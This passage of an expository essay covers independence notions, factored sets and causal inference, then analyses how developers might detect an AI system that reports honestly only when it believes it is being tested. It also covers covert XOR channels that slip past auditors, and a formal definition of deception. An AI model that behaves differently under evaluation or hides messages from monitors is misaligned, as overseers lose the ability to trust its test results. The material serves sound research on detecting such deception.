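Some circuits do have the property, and for a simple reason. One that flips every bit turns ten final zeros into ten final ones. The conjecture is that there is always a reason, and that a fast program can check it. More exactly, some polynomial-time verifier takes a circuit and a hint such that

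- every circuit with the property has a hint, of length polynomial in the circuit's size, that makes the verifier accept; and
- for 99% of random circuits, no hint does.

The verifier may accept some circuits that lack the property. Suppose a circuit leaves its first ten bits alone and scrambles the other twenty. Whether its output ends in zeros then doesn't depend on the first ten bits, so the million inputs provide only 1,024 separate chances. The probability that none succeeds is about 1/e, or 37%, instead of 10⁻⁴⁴⁵. Noticing which bits are separate changes the estimate but doesn't prove that the circuit has the property.

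Nobody appears to have proved or refuted the conjecture. A version that required the verifier to reject every circuit without the property would be equivalent to NP = coNP, a much stronger claim. The Alignment Research Center suspects that the conjecture is true but can't be proved from the standard axioms of set theory, because a proof would have to rule out any circuit having the property by pure luck. *amplifying the computational no coincidence conjecture* shows that, under a plausible extra assumption, the conjecture implies arbitrarily stronger versions of itself.

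The centre is interested in this because it wants to explain, from a trained neural network's internal workings, why the network performs far better than a random one. For this it helps to know when a network's outputs would look random without training. Dunbar and Aaronson (2025), in *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, prove that very wide networks with random weights have nearly independent outputs exactly when the function that each unit applies is nonlinear and averages to zero over inputs drawn from a standard bell curve. Tanh meets this condition, but the popular ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, meets it only if shifted downward. They propose networks that meet the condition as another setting for the conjecture.

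*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) gives some practical support. For wide random networks, calculating how the weights transform the distribution of inputs is a more efficient way to estimate the expected output than running the network on random samples. The paper conjectures that such analysis can match any method of estimation, provided that one also knows how training or selection produced the network. If so, one could estimate how often one chess program beats another without having them play, though chess programs are very different from random networks. In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano, who came back to lead the centre in 2026, calls it very likely that all computational phenomena have good explanations, but gives a less than even chance that finding them for neural networks is not too much harder than training the networks.

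### Where indifference hides the sources

If surprising relations have reasons, an agent might hope to map them and learn, for example, that its own choice and a predictor's forecast are outputs of the same program. After logical induction appeared, Garrabrant considered inferring this kind of "logical causality" from the prices of sentences. Pearl's causal graphs were poorly suited to this because so many mathematical facts determine others. Factored sets can handle such facts, but Garrabrant found another obstacle.

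Take two neighbouring digits of π that are too far along for the agent to compute, and consider three sentences:

- A: the first digit is even.
- B: the second digit is even.
- C: both digits are even or both are odd.

The agent has no reason to favour any of the four combinations of A and B, so it gives each a probability of 1/4. Each sentence then has probability 1/2, any two are independent, and any two determine the third, as with two fair coins and their XOR. The probabilities are symmetric between the three sentences, so they do not encode which are basic and which are derived, although it seems natural to call A and B basic and to say that C derives from them.

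As with biased coins, unequal probabilities would reveal the sources. If A and B are instead the claims that their respective digits are 7s, and C is the claim that both are or neither is, then A and B are the only independent pair.

The problem returns if the agent considers whole digits. The last digit of their sum is independent of each of the two digits separately, but any two of these three numbers determine the third.

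Causal graphs and factored sets both treat independences that the structure does not imply as coincidences, because the distributions that have them make up a vanishingly small share of those that fit the structure. But Garrabrant told Filan that an agent with limited knowledge will often arrive at these distributions, because spreading probability evenly over the alternatives gives values such as 1/2 and 1/4. Filan added that a computer can output only countably many probabilities, out of uncountably many real numbers. A theory that excludes every set of vanishing size might therefore exclude every probability the agent could assign.

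### Factored sets with symmetries

Garrabrant tentatively proposes adding symmetries to the factored set. A symmetry swaps some factors, or some values of a factor, and the model allows only distributions that the swap leaves unchanged. For example, if the factors are five bits and any two can be swapped, the bits must be independent and all have the same probability of being 1. This resembles giving unknown probabilities the same name in Liell-Cock and Staton's programs, since it reduces five unknown probabilities to one.

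Swapping the values 0 and 1 of every bit goes further and forces each probability to be exactly 1/2, which makes the even split part of the model instead of a coincidence.

However, this breaks the fundamental theorem's link between structural independence and independence in every allowed distribution. With two bits and both kinds of swap, the only distribution allowed is the uniform one on four worlds, and in it each bit is independent of the XOR. But the XOR's history still contains both bits, so the XOR is not structurally independent of either. Garrabrant expected the theorem not to carry over in its usual form, and did not know what would happen if one tried to infer structure from data this way.

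In 2021, Garrabrant said this was the extension he was most likely to work on further, because it might apply to embedded agents. It seems to have remained a sketch. Factored space models and Mayer's theory later extended factored sets in other directions, to hidden worlds and to infinitely many factors.

Symmetries alone also can't identify the sources. The uniform distribution on four worlds fits two symmetric models equally well, one with factors A and B and the other with factors A and C. To choose between them, the agent needs something other than probabilities, such as how it would compute each sentence. The obvious program for C first finds both digits, which suggests that the factors are A and B. But different programs can compute the same fact in different ways, so a history derived from a program may reflect the choice of program rather than the fact.

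## What is lost and what is gained for causal inference?

An agent usually has no program it can read to find out where a fact comes from, so it must infer what influences what from observations alone. It needs to know this to act, because good predictors are often useless for changing what they predict. For example, pushing down a barometer's needle doesn't cause a storm, even though a falling barometer predicts one.

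The standard methods of causal inference rely on patterns of independence in data, so what an agent can learn about causes depends on which notion of independence it uses.

### A little noise hides a common effect

Let X₁ and X₂ be two fair coins that land 0 or 1, and let Y be their OR, which is 1 if at least one coin is 1. The coins are independent but become dependent once Y is known. This pattern identifies a collider, X₁ → Y ← X₂. In a chain or fork with Y in the middle, X₁ and X₂ are normally dependent but become independent once Y is known, so the agent can infer the direction of both arrows without an experiment.

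As with the rain and the sprinkler, a table of possible combinations is enough for this, because the coins can't both be 0 when Y is 1.

Now suppose we replace Y with the reading of a sensor that misreports it 1% of the time. All eight combinations of X₁, X₂ and Y are then possible, just as they would be for three unrelated coins, so the three variables are relationally independent of one another, whatever the agent conditions on.

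The probabilities still reveal the common effect:

- Both coins are 0 and Y is 1 with probability 0.25 · 0.01 = 0.0025.
- Y is 1 with probability 0.0025 + 0.75 · 0.99 = 0.745.
- So both coins are 0 given Y = 1 with probability 0.0025 / 0.745, or about 0.3%.
- Each coin by itself is 0 given Y = 1 with probability 0.25 / 0.745, or about 34%. If the coins were independent given Y = 1, both would be 0 about 11% of the time.

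Degrees of possibility can also reveal that the coins are dependent given Y. Suppose the agent gives a wrong reading rank 1 and finds nothing else surprising. When Y is 1, either coin can be 0 with rank 0, because the other may be 1. If the coins were independent given Y, both being 0 would have rank 0 + 0 = 0, but it has rank 1. To use this, the agent needs a way to get degrees from data. *Possibilistic conditional independence* (Sangüesa, Cabós and Cortes) proposes an algorithm called POSSCAUSE, which derives possibility distributions from data, detects independences by measuring how similar the distributions are, and uses the result to build a causal network.

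### Three lamps and their hidden causes

Possibilities alone can sometimes refute a causal model that independence tests can't. Suppose that whenever an agent looks at three lamps, exactly one is on, and each lamp is sometimes the one that's on. Three independent hidden causes can't explain this if each affects only two lamps and the lamps don't affect one another.

Lamps A and B share a cause p, B and C share a cause q, and C and A share a cause r. Physicists call this arrangement the *triangle*. It implies no independence between the lamps, so there is nothing for an independence test to check.

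In *A Combinatorial Solution to Causal Compatibility*, Fraser (2019) asks instead whether any model with this causal structure has the same support as the data. If none does, no choice of probabilities can make the structure fit the data. We can assume that each lamp's two causes determine whether it is on, since any further randomness can be included in the causes.

1. Take a world where A is on, and call its values of p and r p₁ and r₁. A stays on whenever these two values occur, whatever q is, so C stays off. But C doesn't depend on p, so C is off whenever r = r₁.
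2. In the same way, a world where B is on gives a value p₂ such that A is off whenever p = p₂.
3. A world where C is on gives a value q₃ such that B is off whenever q = q₃.
4. The hidden causes are independent, so p₂, q₃ and r₁ can occur together. All three lamps are then off, which never happens.

The triangle is therefore wrong. Either the lamps affect one another, or the triangle leaves out a cause. The proof uses only the relational independence of the hidden causes. Like the proof that every variable has a history, it combines parts of different worlds.

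*The Inflation Technique for Causal Inference with Latent Variables* (Wolfe, Spekkens and Fritz, 2016) first proved this result for lamps that are each on a third of the time. The method is to imagine a larger system made from copies of the original parts. This is easiest to follow with lamps that are always either all on together or all off together.

Suppose the triangle could produce such lamps. We could then build a new system in which A and C still share r, and B and C still share q, but A and B each get their own copy of p. The pair A and C works as before, so A always matches C. B always matches C for the same reason, so A always matches B. But A and B no longer share a cause, so they must be independent, and sometimes one should be on while the other is off. This contradiction shows again that the triangle cannot produce such lamps.

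Information measures can miss a difference that is visible in the table of possibilities. Wolfe and colleagues point out that the triangle *can* produce a distribution with the same entropies as the lamps of which exactly one is on, so no test based only on entropies could tell the two apart.

### A letter and a recovery

Another of Fraser's examples concerns a structure that researchers often use to study treatments. Suppose a clinic sends randomly chosen patients a letter urging them to take a drug. The letter may affect whether a patient takes the drug, which may affect whether they recover. The patient's general health, which nobody records, may affect both whether they take the drug and whether they recover. The letter is supposed to affect recovery only through the drug.

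Now suppose nobody takes the drug, but everyone who got the letter recovers and nobody else does. If the model were right, recovery would then depend only on health. Health is independent of who got the letter, so some patients without a letter should have recovered. The letter must therefore affect recovery in some way other than through the drug.

This structure doesn't imply any independence among the three recorded variables either. The usual refutation uses an inequality. Under this structure, the chance of "no drug, no recovery" without a letter plus the chance of "no drug, recovery" with one can be at most 1, but here the sum is 2. Fraser's argument also refutes the structure, using the two rows of the table.

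### Searching for a hidden-cause model

Fraser turns these arguments into a procedure that works for any causal structure and any finite table of possibilities.

1. For each row of the table, create a world that produces it, and give every hidden cause its own value in that world.
2. Consider every mixture of these values. For the lamps there are three rows and three hidden causes, so there are 3³ = 27 worlds.
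3. Try to fill in the visible variables in every world, so that each depends only on its own causes and every world matches some row of the table.
4. If a choice leads to a contradiction, go back and try another.

If the search succeeds, the completed worlds are a model of the table, and if it fails, no such model exists. Adding more values for the hidden causes can't help, because we could take any larger model, keep one set of hidden values for each row, and delete the rest. The smaller model would still produce every row and no others.

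Fraser used this approach to show that none of three causal structures with hidden variables can produce every distribution, which had been an open question for all three. *The Observational Partial Order of Causal Structures with Latent Variables* (2025) uses the algorithm to compare structures. If one structure can produce a set of possibilities that another can't, some data would distinguish them.

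This method also fails when there is noise, because noise can make every combination of values appear in the table. Variables with no causal links can produce such a full table, and so can any structure with more links, so a full table doesn't rule out any causal structure.

To deal with noisy lamps, Wolfe and colleagues use an inequality between averages. Count "on" as +1 and "off" as −1, and write E for an average over many observations. In the triangle,

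E[AC] + E[BC] ≤ 1 + E[A] · E[B].

Suppose the lamps all match 90% of the time, and the six other patterns share the remaining 10% equally. A and C then match about 93.3% of the time, as do B and C, so E[AC] and E[BC] are both about 0.87. Each lamp is on half the time, so E[A] and E[B] are zero. The left side is about 1.73 and the right side is 1, which refutes the triangle even though all eight patterns occur. For lamps of this kind, the inequality refutes the triangle whenever they all match more than 62.5% of the time. Wolfe and colleagues also found triangle models for every rate up to 50%, so these results left the rates between 50% and 62.5% undecided.

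### What data can show

All of this assumes that the agent knows which combinations are possible. If its records are reliable, observing a combination once proves that it is possible, but no number of trials can prove that a combination is impossible.

With the faulty sensor, both coins are 0 and Y is 1 in one of every 400 trials on average. An agent that runs 400 trials has a 37% chance of never seeing this outcome. In that case its table still shows that the coins are dependent given Y, and the agent correctly identifies Y as their common effect. After 2,000 trials the chance of never seeing the outcome is below 1%, so the agent will almost certainly lose this evidence of dependence. More data therefore makes the relational verdict less useful, even though it strengthens the probabilistic evidence for a common effect.

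The agent could assume that every possible combination has a probability of at least 1%. The chance of never seeing such a combination in 1,000 trials would then be less than one in 20,000, so a combination's absence would be strong evidence that it is impossible. But this assumption relies on probabilities, which the agent was trying to do without.

Probabilistic independence also has a difficulty, which is that conditional independence can be impossible to test usefully. A test of whether X and Y are independent given Z is *valid* at the 5% level if it wrongly reports dependence at most 5% of the time, whatever the true distribution is. Shah and Peters (2018) prove in *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure* that if Z is continuous, such as an exact temperature, a valid test reports dependence at most 5% of the time even when X and Y depend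 strongly on each other given Z. The test is therefore no better at detecting dependence than ignoring the data and reporting dependence at random in 5% of cases.

An example suggests why. Suppose X and Y both equal 1 when the twentieth decimal of Z is odd, and 0 otherwise. Given the exact value of Z, both are constants, so they are independent. But they seem perfectly correlated given Z to anyone who looks at only its first ten decimals. A test could check the twentieth decimal, but Z could determine X and Y in infinitely many other ways, and a valid test has to allow for all of them.

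*Minimax Optimal Conditional Independence Testing* (2020) shows that testing becomes possible if the distributions of X and Y don't change too sharply with Z, which the agent would have to assume. Shah and Peters propose a test that predicts X from Z and Y from Z, then checks whether the errors in the two predictions are correlated. The test is reliable if the predictions are accurate enough, but it misses dependence that leaves the errors uncorrelated.

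Relational independence fails in the opposite direction when Z is continuous. The agent almost never sees the same value of Z twice, so each value usually appears in only one row of its table. X and Y then pass the relational test given Z even if they are closely linked.

If Z has finitely many values, the agent can test whether X and Y are independent separately for each one. A *permutation test* does this by shuffling the recorded values of Y many times and checking how often the shuffled data look as dependent as the real data. But if Z consists of twenty yes-or-no variables, it has over a million values, and the agent will have few observations for most of them.

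### Which bit came first?

Structural independence offers a gain of another kind, because it can sometimes reveal the order of two variables when a causal graph can't. Suppose two machines each hold a bit, X and Y, and an agent records these probabilities:

| X | Y | Probability | X XOR Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.56 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.14 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.06 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.24 | 0 |

One machine sent its bit to the other over a noisy line. Which was the sender?

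If a causal graph contains only X and Y, the agent can't use their probabilities to determine which causes the other. It can write the probabilities as P(x) · P(y | x), which fits X → Y, or as P(y) · P(x | y), which fits Y → X. Every joint distribution over two variables can be written both ways, so both graphs allow the same distributions.

Garrabrant also considers the XOR of the bits, which is 1 when they differ and 0 otherwise. The bits differ with probability 0.14 / 0.70 = 20% when X is 0 and 0.06 / 0.30 = 20% when X is 1, so X is independent of the XOR. Y is not independent of the XOR, because the bits differ about 10% of the time when Y is 0 and about 37% when Y is 1.

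Garrabrant defines X as *before* Y if X's history is a proper part of Y's, meaning that every source of X is also a source of Y, and Y has at least one other source. Let V be the XOR of X and Y, and suppose that X and V are structurally independent.

1. Y and V together determine X, so every factor in X's history is in the history of Y or of V.
2. X and V have no factor in common, so every factor in X's history is in Y's.
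3. X and Y together determine V, so by the same argument every factor in V's history is in Y's.
4. V varies, so its history contains at least one factor. That factor is in Y's history but not in X's.

So X is before Y in every factored space model in which X and V are structurally independent. This fits the obvious explanation that X is the message and the line flips one bit in five whatever the message is. If Y were the message, the line would have to flip 1s almost four times as often as 0s, at exactly the rates that make X and V independent.

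Pearl's method would reach the same conclusion if we included the XOR, V, as a third variable. X and V are independent, and both are relevant to Y, which gives the collider X → Y ← V. Garrabrant's approach includes the XOR automatically, because it treats every partition of the worlds as a variable.

The argument doesn't work in reverse. Let X be whether a household has a car on Monday and Y whether it has one on Tuesday. If households without a car are more likely to get one than owners are to give theirs up, X is not independent of X XOR Y. The agent then can't use this argument to infer that Monday came first.

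### A longer chain, and a choice of concepts

Suppose the second machine passes its bit on to a third, again with some noise, and call the third machine's bit Z. Then X and Z are independent given Y. The chains X → Y → Z and Z → Y → X both imply this independence, and so does the fork X ← Y → Z. We therefore can't determine the order of the bits by fitting a graph to the three of them.

Garrabrant proves that the order must be X, Y, Z if we also consider V, the XOR of the first two bits. X and V are independent, as before. Z depends on each of them, but becomes independent of each once Y is known. It follows that everything in Y's history is also in Z's. If Y doesn't determine Z, then Z's history also contains something that Y's doesn't.

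Garrabrant's model for this example has twelve hidden worlds, although the three bits have only eight combinations. Its factors are the message, whether the line flips it, and a third factor with three values that sets the last bit to 0, 1, or the value of Y.

The same reasoning can help an agent choose its concepts. Garrabrant adapts a puzzle from the philosopher Nelson Goodman, in which a symbol is either 0 or 1 and either blue or green. The agent could describe the symbol by its number and colour, or by its number and whether it is "bleen" (a blue 0 or a green 1) or "grue" (a green 0 or a blue 1). Both descriptions contain the same information. But if number and colour are independent and neither is evenly split, the agent can infer from the data that bleen comes after both. This gives it a reason to treat number and colour as the more basic concepts.

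### Separating the noise from the signal

Other methods also infer direction by finding noise that is independent of one variable but not of the other. *Additive-noise* methods assume that Y is some function of X plus an independent error. For most functions and most kinds of error, no such model fits in the opposite direction, so the agent can tell which variable came first. An important exception is a linear relationship in which both X and the error are normally distributed, because the model then fits equally well both ways.

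For example, let X be the roll of a die, and let Y be the roll plus 1 if a coin lands heads. The difference Y − X is 0 or 1 with equal probability, whatever X is, but it must be 0 if Y is 1 and 1 if Y is 7. Any two of X, Y and the difference determine the third, so Garrabrant's argument applies here too and puts X before Y. The noisy line is also a case of additive noise if we add bits so that 1 + 1 = 0. Garrabrant and colleagues mention an earlier method of causal discovery that uses independence between functions of variables, but it covers only two yes-or-no variables.

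Additive-noise methods fix in advance how the noise combines with the signal. Garrabrant's approach doesn't, so it can find noise that combines in other ways. But with continuous variables, this freedom would let the same argument support both orders. Let X be a parent's height and Y the height of their grown child, and let V be the child's percentile among the children of parents of exactly that height. V is independent of X because a tenth of the children are in the top tenth whatever their parents' height, and likewise for every other percentile range. If the child's height at each percentile increases with the parent's height, Y and V together also determine X. The argument would then imply that X is before Y. The same argument, using the parent's percentile among parents of children of exactly that height, would imply that Y is before X.

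Garrabrant's theorems avoid this contradiction because they cover only finite sets of worlds. With only two possible heights for each person, the percentiles move in large steps, and a suitable V exists only if the probabilities match, as they do for the noisy line. But an agent that measures height in millimetres would find variables that are very nearly independent in both directions. It needs to restrict what counts as noise to avoid drawing both conclusions, much as additive-noise methods do.

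### How safe is faithfulness?

To infer the order of the bits, the agent again has to assume faithfulness, in this case that X and the XOR are independent because they have separate sources. Suppose instead that the second machine was the sender, held a 1 with probability 0.38, and sent its bit over a line that flipped 0s with probability 0.06 / 0.62 and 1s with probability 0.14 / 0.38. The table would be identical, so the agent would wrongly conclude that X came first, and no amount of data could correct the mistake.

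The usual defence, that such a coincidence is infinitely unlikely, fails when the agent's probabilities come from its own indifference between alternatives, as the previous section explained.

The defence is also weaker for finite data, because the agent can't distinguish exact independence from approximate independence. Suppose the bits differ 20% of the time when X is 0 and 25% of the time when X is 1. With 1,000 observations, a standard test at the 5% level would miss this difference more than half the time. An agent that treats every failure to find dependence as structural independence would infer an order from a coincidence that is not very unlikely.

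Some systems produce such coincidences by design. A good thermostat turns up the heating just enough to cancel the cold outside. The indoor temperature then hardly varies with either the heating or the weather, although it depends on both. Anything that controls its surroundings well can hide causal links in this way, so an agent whose world contains other agents has particular reason to be careful about assuming faithfulness.

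Factored space models require faithfulness as much as causal graphs do, but they remove one way it can fail. When one variable determines another, factored space models can represent all the independences, which graphs often can't.

### From examples to a method

Nobody appears to have turned Garrabrant's examples into a practical method or tested one on a large set of real data. Garrabrant describes two obvious approaches, neither of which is known to be efficient. To show that an order does *not* follow from a list of independences, a program could search for a model that fits the list but has a different order. To show that an order does follow, it could search for a proof like the one above.

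The number of variables is another obstacle. Three bits have eight combinations of values, which can be partitioned in 4,140 ways. Each partition counts as a variable, so there are about 8.6 million pairs to test before conditioning on anything. Many pairs will look independent by chance.

Causal graphs have a clear advantage here. Fraser mentions efficient algorithms, such as FCI, that deal with hidden causes by using a simplified kind of graph. Because of this simplification, however, the graph for the triangle is compatible with every distribution, including the one for the three lamps.

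Garrabrant also suggests that an agent might infer structure without finding any independences. Suppose three yes-or-no factors produce six observable outcomes. A distribution over six outcomes has five free parameters, but the factors supply only three, so most distributions over the outcomes can't come from these factors. An agent could check whether its data fit one that can. This is only a suggestion, but the inequality for the lamps shows that such constraints can be informative.

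### Is a perfect copy a different variable?

Another dispute concerns what a variable is. Suppose a gauge always shows exactly the pressure in a boiler. High pressure can burst the boiler, but a high reading can't. In Pearl's graphs, the pressure and the reading are separate variables, with arrows from the pressure to the reading and to the explosion. Forcing the gauge to show a different number therefore wouldn't affect the boiler.

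Garrabrant treats a variable as only a way of dividing up the worlds. If the gauge is right in every world, the pressure and the reading divide the worlds in the same way, so they are the same variable. They then have the same history, and if the pressure is before the explosion, the reading is too. Garrabrant considers this the largest disagreement with Pearl's approach, which treats a variable as more than the information it carries.

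An agent that might tamper with the gauge needs to tell the two apart. It can do so in a factored set by including worlds where the gauge is wrong and a factor for whether somebody has interfered with it. The history of the reading then contains this factor but the history of the explosion doesn't, so the reading is no longer before the explosion. This holds however unlikely the interference is, as long as those worlds are in the set.

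This solution relies on whoever chooses the set of worlds to include the right ones. If the gauge has never been wrong, the data give the agent no reason to include worlds where it is wrong. But Pearl's approach doesn't get the distinction from such data either. Whoever draws the graph has to know that the boiler responds to the pressure and not to the gauge.

### Seeing and doing with degrees of possibility

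Once an agent has a causal graph, it can predict what would happen if it forced a variable to take some value. Pearl writes this intervention as *do*. To calculate its effect with probabilities, one deletes the arrows into the forced variable and leaves the rest of the graph unchanged. Benferhat and Smaoui (2007), in *Réseaux causaux possibilistes pour le traitement des interventions*, show that the same method works with degrees of possibility. They trace the *do* operator to a 1992 paper by Goldszmidt and Pearl, which used Spohn's ranking functions instead of probabilities.

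Here is their numerical example, applied to traffic and a bus. A traffic jam has degree 0.4, and normal traffic has degree 1. The other degrees depend on the traffic:

| | Punctual bus | Late bus |
|---|---|---|
| In normal traffic | 1 | 0.5 |
| In a jam | 0.6 | 1 |

A jam with a punctual bus has degree 0.4 · 0.6 = 0.24. If the agent *sees* that the bus is punctual, a jam becomes more surprising, and its degree falls from 0.4 to 0.24. If the agent *makes* the bus punctual, perhaps by arranging a police escort, this intervention removes the arrow from traffic to bus. The degree of a jam then stays at 0.4, because the punctuality of an escorted bus is not evidence about the traffic.

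Another way to represent interventions is to add a variable for the agent's action, with values such as "leave the bus alone" and "make it punctual". Here degrees have an advantage over probabilities. Benferhat and Smaoui give "leave it alone" degree 1 and every intervention a tiny degree, no higher than the smallest degree in the original model. Since the degree of an event is the highest degree among its worlds, the interventions don't change any of the agent's beliefs about traffic and buses. For example, a jam with a punctual bus still has degree 0.24. The agent can still ask what would happen if it intervened, because the intervention is possible.

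A probabilistic agent sums over worlds, so any positive probability of intervention generally changes its other beliefs. Those beliefs are guaranteed to stay the same only if "leave it alone" has probability 1, but then the agent can't condition on intervening without dividing by zero, which is the problem Emmy had with the five-dollar bill. A very small probability of intervention would often be good enough in practice. In Benferhat and Smaoui's approach, though, the other beliefs stay exactly the same, which also lets their algorithm process a series of observations and interventions without rebuilding its internal representation of the graph each time.

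A bare table of possibilities doesn't share this advantage. If the bus could never be punctual in a jam, letting the agent arrange an escort would add a row to the table, and the agent could no longer infer from a punctual bus that there is no jam. Degrees have the same problem if any combination has degree 0, because even a tiny degree for the escort would make an impossible combination possible. The method therefore needs every combination in the original model to be at least slightly possible.

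## What can each notion reveal about deception?

Causal inference goes wrong if it starts from false records, and an embedded agent gets many of its records from other reasoners, some of whom may gain by misleading it. Developers face this problem when they test an AI system before release. If the system is honest only when it believes it is being tested, they can learn little from good results about how it will behave afterwards.

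This worry is a question about independence. Once the facts are settled, a system's reports should not depend on whether it believes it is in a test. In the earlier notation, the developers want

report ⊥ setting | facts,

where the setting is either a test or ordinary use. They can vary the setting but not the belief itself, so a system that can't tell the two settings apart will pass, whatever it would do if it could.

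### One false report in a hundred, or one in five

Suppose a system makes false reports 1% of the time in tests and 20% of the time in ordinary use. Whether a report is false is relationally independent of the setting, because both true and false reports can occur in each setting.

As with the faulty sensor, the developers' table shows a dependence only until the rarest combination turns up, which here is a false report in a test. They have a 95% chance of seeing one within 300 tests. Once they do, the relational check passes, and it would still pass if the system began to make false reports 90% of the time in ordinary use.

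A probabilistic test needs far fewer trials. With 40 in each setting, the developers can expect about eight false reports in ordinary use and probably none in tests. If they find only five, all in ordinary use, the chance of all five falling there would be 2.7% if the setting made no difference. Fisher's exact test calculates this chance for any such counts. At the 5% level, and looking only for an excess of false reports in ordinary use, it detects a gap of the expected size about 84% of the time. Detecting a smaller gap, such as 1% against 2%, as reliably would take roughly 2,000 trials in each setting.

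The same figures could arise without deception. Perhaps the system gets 1% of easy questions and 20% of hard ones wrong, and the tests contain only easy questions. Or perhaps the developers took their sample of ordinary use from customers' complaints, where false reports are over-represented. The developers can rule out both by tossing a coin to decide whether each question is asked in a test or in ordinary use, and keeping every result.

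### Secrets that leak through frequencies

Researchers in computer security met the same weakness in possibilistic checks when they tried to define secrecy. They wanted people cleared to see classified data to share a computer with people who weren't, without the uncleared users learning anything about the cleared ones. In 1986 Sutherland proposed a condition called *nondeducibility*, which is relational independence between the two groups' views. For any two worlds, there must be a third in which the uncleared users see what they see in the first and the cleared users see what they see in the second. An uncleared user can then never rule out anything that the cleared users might be doing.

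*Secrecy in Multiagent Systems* (Halpern and O'Neill, 2008) shows how little nondeducibility can protect. Bob types a word chosen at random, and the computer displays it on Alice's screen, unless a cosmic ray strikes and the screen shows a random word instead. Suppose there are 1,000 words and a ray strikes 1% of the time. Nondeducibility holds because a ray might have produced whatever Alice sees, so she can't rule out any word. But when she sees a word, the probability that Bob typed it rises from 0.1% to about 99%.

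McLean (1990), in *Security Models and Information Flow*, had already proposed a probabilistic condition to exclude such leaks. Given everything uncleared users have seen so far, the history of the classified data must not change the probability of what they see next. This is the probabilistic version of conditional independence. Gray (1992) developed two probabilistic definitions of secure information flow, the stricter of which is based on McLean's. Gray and Syverson (1998) explain in *A Logical Approach to Multilevel Security of Probabilistic Systems* why the definitions became probabilistic. A system can satisfy Sutherland's condition and still contain a hidden channel that works through probabilities.

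These definitions don't always require a prior. Halpern and O'Neill consider a case where nobody knows how likely Bob is to type each word, or which of several programs he is running. Under suitable assumptions, Alice learns nothing about his initial choice if and only if the probability of each thing she might see is the same whatever he chose. Likewise, the developers of an AI system only need to compare the 1% with the 20%, so they don't need to know how often it will face a test.

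Halpern and O'Neill also treat possibility and probability as two cases of one general definition of secrecy, and suggest trying a scale between them with three levels: impossible, possible but very unlikely, and possible and likely. On that scale Alice's screen does give Bob away, because a mismatch is very unlikely. Whether the scale would expose the AI system depends on which probabilities the developers count as "very unlikely". If they include both 1% and 20%, they will miss the difference.

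Possibilistic models have remained in use partly because they are easier to work with. According to *Abstractions of non-interference security*, the extra detail in a probabilistic model adds significantly to the effort of verifying a system. A possibilistic result can also be useful in itself. If the developers could prove that a system never makes a certain kind of false report in either setting, they wouldn't need to measure any frequencies.

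McLean found that a probabilistic condition can also be too strict. Suppose an uncleared user's program produces values, and the computer must record each one in a classified log before writing it to a public file. The log and the file are then strongly correlated. But the log doesn't influence the file, since the values in both come from the user's program, and nobody learns a secret. McLean concludes that a true breach requires causal as well as statistical dependence.

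### Encrypted messages and shared sources

Probabilistic tests can also miss a leak. Encrypting a message by XORing it with a random key, as described earlier, makes the ciphertext probabilistically independent of the message, even though the two share a source.

Halpern and O'Neill describe a system, adapted from earlier work on security, where this matters. At each step the computer shows a fair random bit to a program that has access to secrets. The program enters a bit of its own, and the computer publishes the XOR of the two. If the program wants to leak a secret bit, it enters the XOR of the secret and the random bit:

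| Secret | Random bit | Program enters | Computer publishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The published bit always equals the secret. But an auditor who compares what the program enters with what the computer publishes will find them independent, because the random bit makes 0 and 1 equally likely entries whatever the secret is.

However, the program's entry and the published bit are structurally dependent if the factors are the secret and the random bit. The history of the entry contains both factors and the history of the published bit contains the secret, so the histories overlap.

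The auditor could have used probabilities to catch the leak, by comparing the published bit with the secret. Halpern and O'Neill therefore attribute the failure to the choice of variables, and say the auditor's model should include what the program is trying to send as well as what it enters. But an auditor who doesn't know what a program might be hiding can't be sure of choosing the right variables. Checking more variables one at a time may not help, since several can each be independent of a secret that they reveal together. This can't happen with structural independence because, by the law of composition, variables that are each structurally independent of a secret are also jointly independent of it.

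### Why transcripts are not enough

To use structural independence, the auditor has to know the factors. Records of past results aren't enough to identify them, as with two fair coins and their XOR. Even with a full list of messages, keys and encrypted forms, the auditor can't tell whether the factors are the message and the key or the message and the encrypted form.

The auditor can choose between the models by running the encryption again with the same key and a different message. The encrypted form changes, so the message is in its history. This test requires control over the mechanism, including its random numbers, which a transcript doesn't provide.

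Developers can try the same thing with an AI system. They run a conversation with and without a cue that suggests a test, keeping everything else the same, including the random numbers the system uses to choose its words. If a true report becomes false even once, that proves the report depends on the cue.

Structural dependence on the setting does not prove deception. Consider an honest system that makes mistakes 1% of the time in both settings, but where the cue, an extra sentence in the prompt, changes which questions it gets wrong. If its mistakes in the two settings are unrelated, about 2% of its reports will switch between true and false when the cue changes. The reports then depend structurally on the setting, even though the system makes false reports equally often in both. In a large neural network, nearly any part of the input might affect nearly any output, so a structural check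 would probably flag honest and dishonest systems alike. To tell them apart, the developers would still need to know how often each system makes false reports in each setting.

### Deception in a causal game

None of these checks involves what the system is trying to do. Ward, Everitt and colleagues (2023), in *Honesty Is the Best Policy*, include intentions in a formal definition of deception. They use *structural causal games*, which are causal graphs with added points for each player's decisions and rewards. As Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023) restate it in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, a player S deceives a player T about a claim if

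1. S intentionally causes T's decision;
2. T believes the claim, and it is false; and
3. S does not believe the claim.

The definition bases beliefs and intentions on behaviour. A player believes a claim if it acts as though it had observed that the claim is true, and would have acted differently if it had observed that the claim is false. Roughly, S intends an outcome if that outcome is its reason for choosing one policy over another, so S would be willing to switch policies if the outcome were guaranteed anyway.

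Sahbane and colleagues illustrate this with a war game between S and T. S is strong with probability 0.9 and weak otherwise, and only S knows which. S defends or retreats, and T sees which before deciding whether to attack. T wants to attack only if S is weak. S gets 2 points for avoiding an attack and 1 point for defending if strong or retreating if weak.

If T attacks only when S retreats, an honest S earns 3 points when strong and 1 when weak, an average of 2.8. An S that always defends earns 3 when strong and 2 when weak, an average of 2.9, so S always defends. T's best response is then never to attack when S defends, because S is strong nine times in ten.

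When S is weak, this is deception about the claim that S is strong. T believes the claim, because T acts as if S were strong and would have attacked if it had seen that S was weak. S doesn't believe it, because S would defend either way. S also intends T not to attack, because if T were never going to attack, S would earn 3 points by being honest and only 2.9 by defending, so it would have no reason to defend when weak.

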